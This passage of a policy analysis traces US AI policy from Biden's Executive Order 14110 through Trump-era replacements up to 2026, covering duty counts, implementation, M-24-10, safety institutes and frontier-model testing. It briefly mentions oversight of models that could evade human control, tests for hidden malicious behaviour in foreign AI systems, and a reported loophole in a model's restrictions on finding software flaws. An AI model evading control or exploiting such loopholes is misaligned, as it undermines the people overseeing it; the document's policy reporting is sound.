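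The rules excluded AI in national security systems, which Biden left to a separate memorandum due within 270 days. Much of section 10, which takes up about 16% of the order's text, has little to do with harm. Large parts of it are about hiring AI specialists and helping agencies buy and use AI. Biden also discouraged agencies from imposing broad bans on generative AI.

### What Stanford's count shows

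*By the Numbers* (2023), an analysis by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and colleagues two weeks after the signing, counted 150 requirements in the order. More than 50 federal bodies had primary responsibility for them. The largest topic was recruiting AI specialists into government, with 21 requirements (14%).

One passage of the analysis says the safety section has the most duties, while a chart caption says innovation and government use have the most. Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker lists 30 duties under safety and 36 under innovation, so the passage is wrong. Government use probably has about 34, since the analysis says the three sections together contain around two-thirds of the total.

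In the table below, the figures for sections 4 to 7 come from the tracker. The approximate figures for sections 8 and 9 come from counting the order's clauses in the same way.

| Section | Share of text | Duties | Duties with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Safety and security | 25% | 30 | 90% |
| 5. Innovation and competition | 15% | 36 | 72% |
| 6. Workers | 3% | 6 | 50% |
| 7. Civil rights | 9% | 14 | 64% |
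| 8. Consumers, patients and students | 8% | about 12 | about 83% |
| 9. Privacy | 3% | about 8 | 50% |

Stanford HAI classed 23 of the 30 safety duties, or 15% of all duties in the order, as concerning safety standards, cybersecurity and CBRN threats. The tracker lists eight on standards and testing, nine on infrastructure and cybersecurity, and six on CBRN threats. The other seven safety duties concern synthetic content, federal data and military AI. Sections 6 to 9 contain about 40 duties on present harms, or 27% of the order's total, so these outnumber the safety duties.

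Stanford's count of requirements includes some that only encourage someone to take an action or ask them to consider it. These make up about eight of the 40 requirements in sections 6 to 9, but only one of the 30 in the safety section. Without them, the number of binding requirements is nearly even, at about 32 and 29.

Deadlines favour the safety section more clearly. In that section, 90% of the duties had a deadline, compared with about 65% across sections 6 to 9. Its deadlines were also often shorter. Those that ran from the signing were all 270 days or less, while officials had a year to produce the reports or guidance on criminal justice, hiring and education. Deadlines matter because Stanford HAI's earlier research on AI orders found that agencies verifiably completed duties with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than those without.

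Deadlines depend on more than the level of concern, however. Stanford's researchers suggested that many short deadlines might reflect work already under way, or a wish to finish before a new president could revoke the order. Some duties also don't suit a deadline, such as the attorney general's enforcement of civil rights law, which is ongoing in a way that delivering a report is not.

The order's treatment of catastrophic risks and present harms differed most in the power it used over companies. For catastrophic risks, it relied on a statute to compel private developers to report to the government, and its cloud clauses prepared further rules for private firms. Its provisions on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy included no equivalent power.

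### How people reacted

In Just Security's *Experts React* (2023), a law and policy journal's collection of short responses to the order, Paul Barrett of New York University found "a lot to like". But he feared that by addressing almost every imaginable risk, the administration might fail to put present dangers ahead of "more speculative concerns" about humanity's survival. He thought deepfakes, political misinformation and fraud needed immediate attention.

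The order's text partly supports Barrett. It deals with deepfakes mainly by commissioning a report and guidance, it encourages regulators to act on fraud, and none of its duties mention misinformation. His description of the competing concerns fits the text less well. The duties on large-scale risks mostly concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and infrastructure, and the administration did not present any of these risks as a threat to human survival.

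Justin Hendrix, editor of the website Tech Policy Press, wrote that although the order gives work to nearly every federal agency, "it is primarily a national security order". This better describes the parts of the order that had legal force over companies than the order as a whole, since the safety section has only a quarter of the text and a fifth of the duties.

Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that works on civil liberties, considered the planned rules for government AI "fairly robust" but argued that the exemptions for national security and intelligence "create huge loopholes". Intelligence and military systems can also discriminate or violate privacy, so she thought the order's principles should have covered them from the start. Biden did require the later memorandum to address risks to people's rights. Bishop Garrison of George Mason University thought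 the administration should have released it with the order, because the delay suggested that security needs might outweigh rights.

Other critics thought the safety section went too far. The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter in which Senator Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican, called the order a plan to control AI development and decide what content Americans could see. He also wrote that the order let officials monitor every company that was considering developing an AI model. The temporary thresholds were much narrower than he described. The safety section also did not give officials power to remove or block speech. Its clauses on synthetic content called for a report and guidance, and for labels on the government's own material.

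### The dispute over RAND's role

Cruz sent his letter to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments. The dispute over RAND's part in the order began in December 2023 with *Think Tank Tied to Tech Billionaires Played Key Role in Biden's AI Order*, an article that Brendan Bordelon wrote for Politico. According to the Senate Commerce Committee letter, Politico reported that a senior RAND information scientist and other staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. DailyAI's summary of the article, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), connects RAND's work with the reporting requirements.

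Politico's concern was partly about money. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a gift of $10.5 million to RAND in October 2023, the month Biden signed the order. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend it at his discretion. An earlier Open Philanthropy gift of $5.5 million paid for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that worked on catastrophic risks among other causes, got most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

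Matheny and Jeff Alstott, the senior information scientist, had also both worked in the White House before they joined RAND. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* repeats Politico's description of them as "well-known effective altruists". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters prioritize catastrophic AI risks.

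The charge extended an older one. Two weeks before the order, Lazzaro (2023) described in *Fortune* an earlier Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In December the House science committee also took up the issue, worried about RAND's influence on NIST's work under the order, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023).

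RAND did not deny helping. DailyAI reported that its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to research critical topics and share the results. According to Cruz, RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had provided technical expertise when policymakers asked for it. Cruz claimed that Matheny had openly admitted RAND's help with the drafting. That claim conflicts with the spokesperson's statement only if Matheny meant his own work rather than his staff's.

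The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much RAND contributed. Cruz argued that the order included all six policy recommendations that Alstott had made to Congress in September 2023. Such an overlap could reflect RAND's influence, but the White House may also have already had similar plans and asked like-minded experts for help. Comparing RAND's drafts with the signed text would provide much stronger evidence.

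The money is even weaker evidence. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traces similar links between Open Philanthropy and Biden's technology advisers, but notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Ben Buchanan, one of those advisers, told the paper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Cruz also suspected that the order would protect established AI companies. But the reporting rule burdened whoever trained the largest models, which would tend to be those same companies.

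If Politico was right, people concerned about catastrophic risks helped write the order's most forceful rules. That would support part of the distraction argument, because it would show that a well-funded group had unusual access to the drafting. To show that this weakened the sections on present harms, critics would still need evidence that the White House dropped or softened a duty on discrimination, fraud or surveillance to make room for section 4. The president's limited authority over independent regulators already explains some of the softer wording.

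## Executive Order 14110: what was carried out before its repeal

On 29 January 2024, the White House listed 29 completed actions in its first progress statement on the order and said agencies had finished every task due within 90 days, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The month before, Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican chair of a House subcommittee on government technology, had doubted that agencies would meet the deadlines because "their track record is pretty useless".

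### Stanford's 90-day check

Stanford HAI (2024) checked the White House's claims by looking for public evidence that each task had been carried out. It marked a task "implemented" only if it found enough evidence outside the White House's own fact sheet, such as an agency announcement or independent reporting. "In progress" covered tasks that were partly done, had unclear progress or needed continuing work. If it found no conclusive evidence, it marked the task "not verifiably implemented".

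Of the 21 duties due by day 90, the researchers verified 11 (52%) as implemented and eight (38%) as in progress. They couldn't confirm the other two. In their February 2024 analysis, they combined the first two groups and reported a 90% success rate, but their later summary, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, reports only the 52% verified as implemented. They also found early work on eight tasks that the White House hadn't mentioned.

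The Department of Homeland Security did not publish details of the assessments it had received on AI risks to critical infrastructure, and the Commerce Department did not reveal what AI companies had told it. The researchers accepted that security could justify this secrecy, since even a list of agencies that were late might show an attacker where to look. They relied on public statements and press reports to mark both tasks as in progress.

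According to a White House fact sheet, the Department of Transportation had set up a working group on AI and asked several advisory bodies for advice on using AI safely in transport. The researchers found no other evidence of this, so they marked the work as unverified, but it may still have happened. For example, the main public evidence for the health department's AI task force was at first an official's testimony to Congress, but Stanford HAI later confirmed through press reports and its own contacts that the group was active.

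These labels therefore depend on how much work officials did, how public the task was, and whether it had an end point. The order required companies to report "on an ongoing basis", so the researchers could not call that duty finished. But the heads of the federal civil rights offices only had to meet once to discuss algorithmic discrimination. They met in January 2024, and the Justice Department published a summary the next day. The task then counted as done, whether or not anyone later brought a discrimination case.

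### Completion by kind of risk

Stanford's line-by-line tracker, last updated in June 2024, lets readers compare section 4 of the order, on safety and security, with sections 6 and 7, on workers and civil rights.

| Tasks due within 180 days | Section 4 | Sections 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 12 | 8 |
| Verified as done | 7 (58%) | 6 (75%) |
| In progress | 5 (42%) | 0 |
| Not verifiable | 0 | 2 (25%) |

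The tracker lists 75% of the tasks in sections 6 and 7 as finished, compared with 58% in section 4. Including tasks in progress raises section 4 to 100% and leaves sections 6 and 7 at 75%. There are also so few tasks that a single one changes a percentage by 8 to 13 points, so the tracker doesn't show that agencies worked harder on either kind of risk.

The seven finished tasks in section 4 produced two proposed requirements for cloud companies, a Treasury report on banks' cybersecurity, safety guidelines for infrastructure operators, a report to the president on AI and weapons, a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and a project with industry to put that screening into practice. None dealt specifically with loss of control. The Commerce Department finished its task on foreign resellers of cloud computing three months early, but it only had to propose a rule.

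The finished tasks in sections 6 and 7 were mostly guidance and reports. The housing department explained how existing law against discrimination applies to tenant-screening software and to housing advertisements. The health and agriculture departments published plans for the automated systems that states use to run benefits. Stanford's researchers were again lenient when they accepted a page of questions and answers for federal contractors as the required best practices for employers. The page did not mention job displacement, which the order had told the Secretary of Labor to cover. The two tasks they could not verify were a report on support for workers displaced by AI and advice on hiring technical specialists into law enforcement.

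Across the whole order, 69 tasks were due within 180 days. The White House said all were complete, and Stanford HAI could confirm 49 (71%).

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had better access because it could examine internal documents and interview officials. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 tasks GAO selected. But those tasks concerned management and hiring, such as setting up a White House AI council and reviewing pay rules, so the finding provides almost no information about present harms or catastrophic risks.

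For tasks due after June 2024, the public record relies more heavily on the administration's own statements. Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (2024) listed actions announced 270 days after the order. NIST had sent the White House its report on synthetic content, the order's main requirement on sexual deepfakes. Two White House offices had also issued a nonbinding "call to action" against AI-generated and other image-based sexual abuse.

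### M-24-10, the main instrument on present harms

OMB, the White House budget office, issued the rules that the order required for the government's own use of AI on 28 March 2024, the last day allowed. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known by its number, M-24-10, applied to two overlapping kinds of AI:

- Rights-impacting AI produces an output that serves as a principal basis for a decision about a particular person or organisation, with a significant effect on their civil rights, privacy, equal opportunities or access to critical services.
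- Safety-impacting AI produces an action, or a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

OMB also listed purposes that it presumed would qualify, including predicting whether someone will reoffend, screening tenants, allocating care under public insurance and controlling nuclear reactors or power grids. M-24-10 could therefore help prevent some very large accidents, but only those caused by an agency's own AI outside national security systems.

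Before using AI of either kind, an agency had to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and have the results reviewed by someone who had not directly helped develop it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, review it at least once a year, train the staff who operated it and give the public a plain-language description.

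Agencies using rights-impacting AI also had to apply the other safeguards listed in the order, such as checks for discrimination and, where practicable, human review. Beyond these, OMB required agencies to tell people when AI had led to a decision against them and, where practicable, to let them opt out. If an agency could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the system to make decisions.

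Under OMB's rules, an American agency using a system like the one behind the Dutch fraud accusations would have had to notify people whom the AI had wrongly flagged and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human. It would not have had to let them opt out, because OMB exempted systems used solely to detect fraud.

#### Waivers and extensions

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to apply the minimum practices or stop using the AI until they did. There were three ways to avoid that deadline:

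1. An agency's Chief AI Officer could determine that a system on OMB's list did not in fact meet either definition.
2. The same officer could waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".
3. OMB could grant an extension of up to one year, which it would not renew.

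Under the first two options, an agency could excuse itself, but its officer had to write a risk assessment and inform OMB within 30 days. Agencies also had to publish summaries of these decisions, as far as law and government policy allowed.

#### Did agencies comply?

Agencies prepared for M-24-10 much better than for earlier orders on AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) looked at 24 major agencies and 11 other large ones in October 2024 and found that 86% had published either a compliance plan or a statement that they did not use AI covered by the rules. Only 12% of the agencies covered by a 2019 order on AI had published the plans it required.

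Putting the practices into effect was harder. Martorana (2025), writing as the government's chief information officer, gave the official figures in *AI in Action*. By 16 December 2024, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of their rights-impacting and safety-impacting uses, and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing or opting out. Many people therefore had no established way to challenge a decision, though this does not prove that agencies broke the rules, since OMB required appeals processes only where practicable.

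Martorana also wrote that OMB had granted extensions "in select cases". MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reports that 206 of the 227 uses agencies had identified as rights-impacting or safety-impacting received an extension. At most 21 uses, or 9%, therefore had to meet the full set of practices by the original deadline. This is compatible with Martorana's percentages, because a system could have an impact assessment and still need more time for another practice. Independent evaluation was among the practices that agencies most often asked for more time to complete.

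FedScoop, another news site about government technology, reported that a single department, Veterans Affairs, accounted for 145 of the 227 uses. By 23 January 2025, after more agencies had reported, the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* listed 351 such uses, so the December percentages do not describe the final list.

Trump revoked the order 50 days after the December deadline. The revocation did not automatically end M-24-10, but his administration later replaced it. Most of the affected systems had not yet reached their deadline for full compliance, so there was little time to learn whether the rules reduced discrimination or wrongful denials.

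### Company reports to the Commerce Department

The order addressed catastrophic risks mainly through its reporting rule for the most powerful models. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that her department was using the Defense Production Act to survey companies, which would have to tell the department whenever they trained a new large language model and share their safety results.

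The White House counted this duty as complete, but Stanford HAI did not, because the department had not disclosed which companies had to comply, and companies, lobbyists and members of Congress were resisting the rule. On the separate duty to report large computing clusters, Stanford HAI noted that Raimondo had not explicitly mentioned clusters. National Law Review's *300 Days Since Biden’s AI Executive Order* (2024) also recorded that the department had compelled developers to report, but its wording was close to the White House's.

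In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the survey a regular requirement, with quarterly reports from companies that trained models or owned computing clusters above set thresholds. The department had not finalized this regulation or its January 2024 proposal on foreign customers of cloud companies when Trump revoked the order.

The government therefore used legal power over AI developers, but the public could not see how well it worked. Anyone can check whether an agency published a compliance plan under M-24-10, but without the company reports, nobody outside government can tell whether they revealed a dangerous model or led an official to act on one.

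### The US AI Safety Institute

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, Raimondo announced a safety institute, which the order had not mentioned. It would be part of NIST and help carry out the order. Its announced purpose covered both kinds of risk. It would support standards for safety, security and testing, and provide places where researchers could "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts".

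The institute's work focused more on catastrophic risks than on present harms. Its first draft guidelines for developers, published in July 2024, were about preventing misuse of dual-use foundation models. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on keeping advanced AI under human control, became its head of AI safety. The institute also planned to support research on watermarking AI-generated content, which is more relevant to deepfakes and fraud.

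The institute had no power to demand a model or block its release. In August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It then worked with its British counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on abilities including biology and cyberattacks. The reporting rule could compel a company to disclose its own test results, but the institute needed the company's consent to run tests itself.

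Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, a small sum compared with the cost of building the software it was meant to examine.

### Money on each side

M-24-10 came with little money of its own. Stanford HAI found that 65% of agencies had not specifically requested funding for AI initiatives in their 2025 budgets. Those that had requested funding sought an average of $270,000 to run their Chief AI Officer's office, excluding the Defense Department's much larger request. The safety institute's $10 million was about 37 times that average. Of the publicly named AI officers, 89% already had another main job, such as chief information officer. In their compliance plans, agencies often cited a shortage of resources as a barrier to using AI responsibly.

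These sums don't show that money was diverted from work on present harms to work on catastrophic risks. The $270,000 is a request, the $10 million is a limit set by Congress, and AI officers were supposed to promote AI as well as control it. The National Science Foundation also launched a $23 million initiative on privacy-enhancing technologies, more than twice the institute's budget, but this money was for research and did not help an agency check its benefits software for bias.

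### Was one agenda words and the other action?

Catastrophic risks and present harms each had one binding instrument and a good deal of voluntary work around it. This record doesn't fit the distraction argument, under which we would expect action on catastrophic risks and only words on present harms.

| | M-24-10 | Company reporting | AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Present harms | Catastrophic risks | Both, but mainly catastrophic risks in practice |
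| Who had to act | Federal agencies | AI developers and cluster owners | Companies that agreed to take part |
| What they had to do | Test, monitor, notify people, or stop using the AI | Disclose information | Give access to models |
| Could it stop a system? | Yes, if an agency was using it | No | No |
| Position in January 2025 | In force, with many extensions | Survey begun, regulation only proposed | Testing under voluntary agreements |

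Companies could still release a model after reporting an alarming test result. M-24-10 was stricter, but it applied only to federal agencies, which had to stop using any software they could not bring up to the minimum practices unless they had a waiver or an extension.

Regulators also finished some binding rules on present harms in the private sector. In March 2024 the Federal Trade Commission issued a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies, including with AI. The health department issued a final rule confirming that bans on discrimination in health programmes apply to AI and clinical algorithms. Both rules had more lasting legal force than the Commerce Department's unfinished regulation. The order deserves limited credit for the impersonation rule, since it had only encouraged the Commission to consider using its powers, and the Commission could have issued the rule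 without it.

Elsewhere, agencies mostly gave companies advice on present harms. The Labor Department's guidance on AI in hiring restated federal contractors' duties under existing law and suggested good practices, but created no new obligations.

*The White House*, a chapter of a report by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued that Biden could have gone further without Congress by using a federal procurement law to require safeguards for AI that hires, monitors or manages contractors' staff. The law lets the president set conditions for federal contractors, who employ about one in five American workers. The administration had already used it to impose a Covid vaccine-or-test rule and a $15 minimum wage on contractors, but opponents won court orders against both. The think tank thought the courts' reasons would not apply to AI safeguards.

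If it was right, the soft wording on workers was partly a choice and not just a result of the president's limited authority over independent regulators. That choice may have had nothing to do with catastrophic risks, since those defeats in court gave White House lawyers a separate reason to avoid that law.

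## What the United States and Britain kept and cut after January 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

What happened to each measure depended on how far officials had got with it. Mandatory reporting by companies, the strongest measure on catastrophic risks, lapsed because the Commerce Department had only proposed the regulation that would have made it permanent. M-24-10, the strongest measure on present harms, stayed in force until OMB replaced it. The Federal Trade Commission's rule against impersonation was unaffected because the Commission had issued it under its own powers.

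Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which made American "dominance" in AI the aim of federal policy. He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that aim. His advisers had 180 days to write an action plan, and OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10. The review covered safeguards against both biased software and bioweapons, and the order did not specify which to keep.

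### The rules for the government's own AI

OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, on 3 April 2025. It merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one category, "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as civil rights, privacy, access to housing or credit, health or critical infrastructure. OMB kept a list of uses that it presumed to be high-impact.

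| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment | Required | Required, including effects on civil rights and privacy |
| Independent review | Required | Part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring after deployment | Required | Required |
| Trained operators | Required | Required |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | Where appropriate |
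| Separate checks for discrimination | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Telling people that AI led to a decision against them | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Letting people opt out | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions of up to a year | 3 April 2026 |

OMB kept most of the safeguards, and the three it dropped had applied only to rights-impacting AI. An agency still had to stop using a high-impact system that did not meet the remaining safeguards, unless its Chief AI Officer granted a waiver. Dropping the notice requirement weakens the right to appeal. A family wrongly flagged by benefits software may be able to ask for a human reviewer, but the agency no longer has to tell them that software was involved.

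### A new meaning for bias

Trump kept the word "bias" but changed its meaning. Biden's order was mainly about software that treats people unequally, for example by rejecting Black rental applicants more often. In Executive Order 14179, Trump called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", which concerns the political slant of what a model writes.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 used the new meaning. It recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that many organisations use. It also recommended that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them objective and free from ideological bias. That month Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", to put the buying rule into effect.

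Supporters count this as an achievement. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* credits Trump with repealing burdensome rules and DEI requirements, and with blocking "ideologically biased AI products" from federal procurement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the order as one of the administration's attempts to control speech. Whichever is right, the new rule doesn't address the discrimination that the old one covered. A chatbot could treat both parties' views evenly while a screening tool built on the same model rejected qualified applicants because of their race.

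Existing civil rights law still applied to AI, but Trump also narrowed its enforcement. In April 2025 he told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, in which a rule that looks neutral harms one group more than others. Biased software often causes this kind of harm because it can discriminate without anyone intending it to.

In December 2025 President Trump turned to state AI laws, signing an order on a national policy framework for AI. The order led to an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Colorado's law requires developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and the order criticised it because it might force models to give false answers. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department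 later intervened in a lawsuit against the Colorado law by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

The administration's dispute with state law extended beyond discrimination. California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of frontier models to assess catastrophic risks, and a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury. Depending on its wording, such an override could remove state protections against present harms or catastrophic risks.

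### Sexual deepfakes and fraud

The federal government acted more strongly against some present harms under Trump than under Biden. Biden had dealt with AI-generated intimate images mainly by commissioning a report and guidance. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a bipartisan law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. The law also requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Biden's order imposed no binding duty on private companies for any present harm.

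In March 2026 the White House published the National AI Legislative Framework, a set of recommendations for Congress. In the first pillar, the White House asks Congress to build on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the law on intimate images, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan* (2026) objected to press coverage that described the framework simply as deregulation. It counted five of the seven pillars as calls for new federal action, including on child safety and AI-enabled fraud. However, these are requests to Congress and have much less force than the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

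### Biosecurity and DNA screening

Biden's order had required scientists with federal grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The rule fell with the order, but Trump renewed it in May 2025 through Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research. Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, describes the new provision as a renewal of the old one and shows that the Action Plan would go further in two ways:

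- **Enforcement:** The plan calls for mechanisms to enforce the rule, so that the government would no longer rely on suppliers' own statements that they comply.
- **Split orders:** A customer can divide a dangerous sequence into fragments, order them from different companies and assemble them later. Biden's screening framework did not fully address this. The plan calls for suppliers to share data so that they can spot such customers.

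Hopkins wanted an outside body to hold the shared data so that suppliers couldn't see each other's customers, but thought this would probably need money from Congress.

The White House science office missed the early August 2025 deadline that Trump's order had set for the revised screening framework.

The plan also told federal scientists to keep building tests of whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon. Hopkins approved, but warned that dozens of expensive tests for many small biological risks would be hard to sustain. It recommended putting pandemics first.

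The plan also covered loss of control, although not under that name. It recommended a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), methods of controlling AI systems and robustness against attack. It did not connect this work to any danger to humanity, and it set no limits on systems that developers could not control.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

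On 3 June 2025 the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The old institute's early work was mainly on catastrophic misuse, but its stated purpose had covered both emerging risks and "known impacts", and the new centre's remit dropped the latter.

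In September 2026 Trump said that the government would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). CAISI then changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill's *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). The renaming changed little of substance. The remit on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely follows the one on its earlier page, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, with "SI" in place of "AI".

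Under that remit, CAISSI makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also looks for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign adversaries' AI systems, and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. The remit does not mention bias, discrimination, privacy, workers or loss of control. The word "demonstrable" makes loss of control harder to add, because the case for that risk depends heavily on forecasts about future systems.

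The centre's testing grew within this narrower field. The old institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). These agreements still depend on the companies' consent.

The centre's independence is less certain. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An agency that answers directly to political staff may find it harder to publish a test result that embarrasses those staff or a company they favour.

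### Executive Order 14409

Trump addressed frontier models again in an executive order on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) fills three pages in the Federal Register, compared with 36 for Biden's order.

The new order contains nine duties, counted by the method used for Executive Order 14110. Six are about defending computer systems, for example by forming a clearinghouse where companies and government share newly found software flaws. Two are about frontier models, and one is about prosecuting crime. Eight of the nine had deadlines of 30 or 60 days.

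#### Testing and early access

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Trump also told officials to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could ask whether an unfinished model qualified, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would receive it early.

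The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to those partners, not necessarily before it releases it to the public. Summaries of the order often leave this unclear. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump held it back over concerns that it would stifle innovation.

| | Executive Order 14110, reporting rule | Executive Order 14409, framework |
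|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Five-part definition, with public computing thresholds | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Dangers in the definition | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Who sets the threshold | Secretary of Commerce | Director of the NSA |
| What developers provide | Reports on training, security and tests | Access to the model itself |
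| Force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Access to a model lets officials run their own tests, so they can learn more than they would from a company's report. But Biden's thresholds were public, so a company could estimate before training whether its model would exceed them, while under Trump's framework it has to ask whether its model is covered.

Trump wrote in section 3(c) that nothing in that section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause only denies that the section creates a power to impose such requirements, and it doesn't affect any power that agencies already have under other laws. Matt Petit, one of the commentators collected by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, described it more broadly, as a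 prohibition on such requirements.

#### Does it address harm to people's rights?

The order has no provision on discrimination, civil rights, privacy or workers. Its only provision on a present harm is section 4, in which Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The section cites the laws on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, but only for crimes that involve illegal access to a computer. It would not normally cover a criminal who clones a relative's voice to ask for money, the example Biden used when he signed his order.

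Executive Order 14409 also omits most catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and loss of control. But a national security memorandum that Trump signed three days later calls for AI systems in that field to be "steerable, and controllable", according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service sees an apparent shift from safety to security in these policies.

Steven Tiell, another contributor to the collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, objected that the order does not address how agencies should use AI responsibly once they have it. His example was health agencies using AI in clinical care and benefits decisions. M-25-21 already addresses much of this, but its safeguards are the ones OMB had cut back.

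#### How officials carried it out

On 12 June, ten days after Trump refused to license models, the Commerce Department took two models out of public use by ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to them. The models were Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for the general public. The Brennan Center reports that another company had apparently warned the department about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The department used its power over exports of sensitive technology, not the new order, and the classified tests did not yet exist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

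On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said the government had requested this. The administration approved a broad launch in early July. The Center for American Progress concluded from these events that the United States now has a "de facto" licensing system, because a developer that has watched the government block a competitor's models can hardly refuse a request. It conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wanted Congress to set rules for such decisions and let companies challenge them in court. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) similarly described a shift from a hands-off policy to interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

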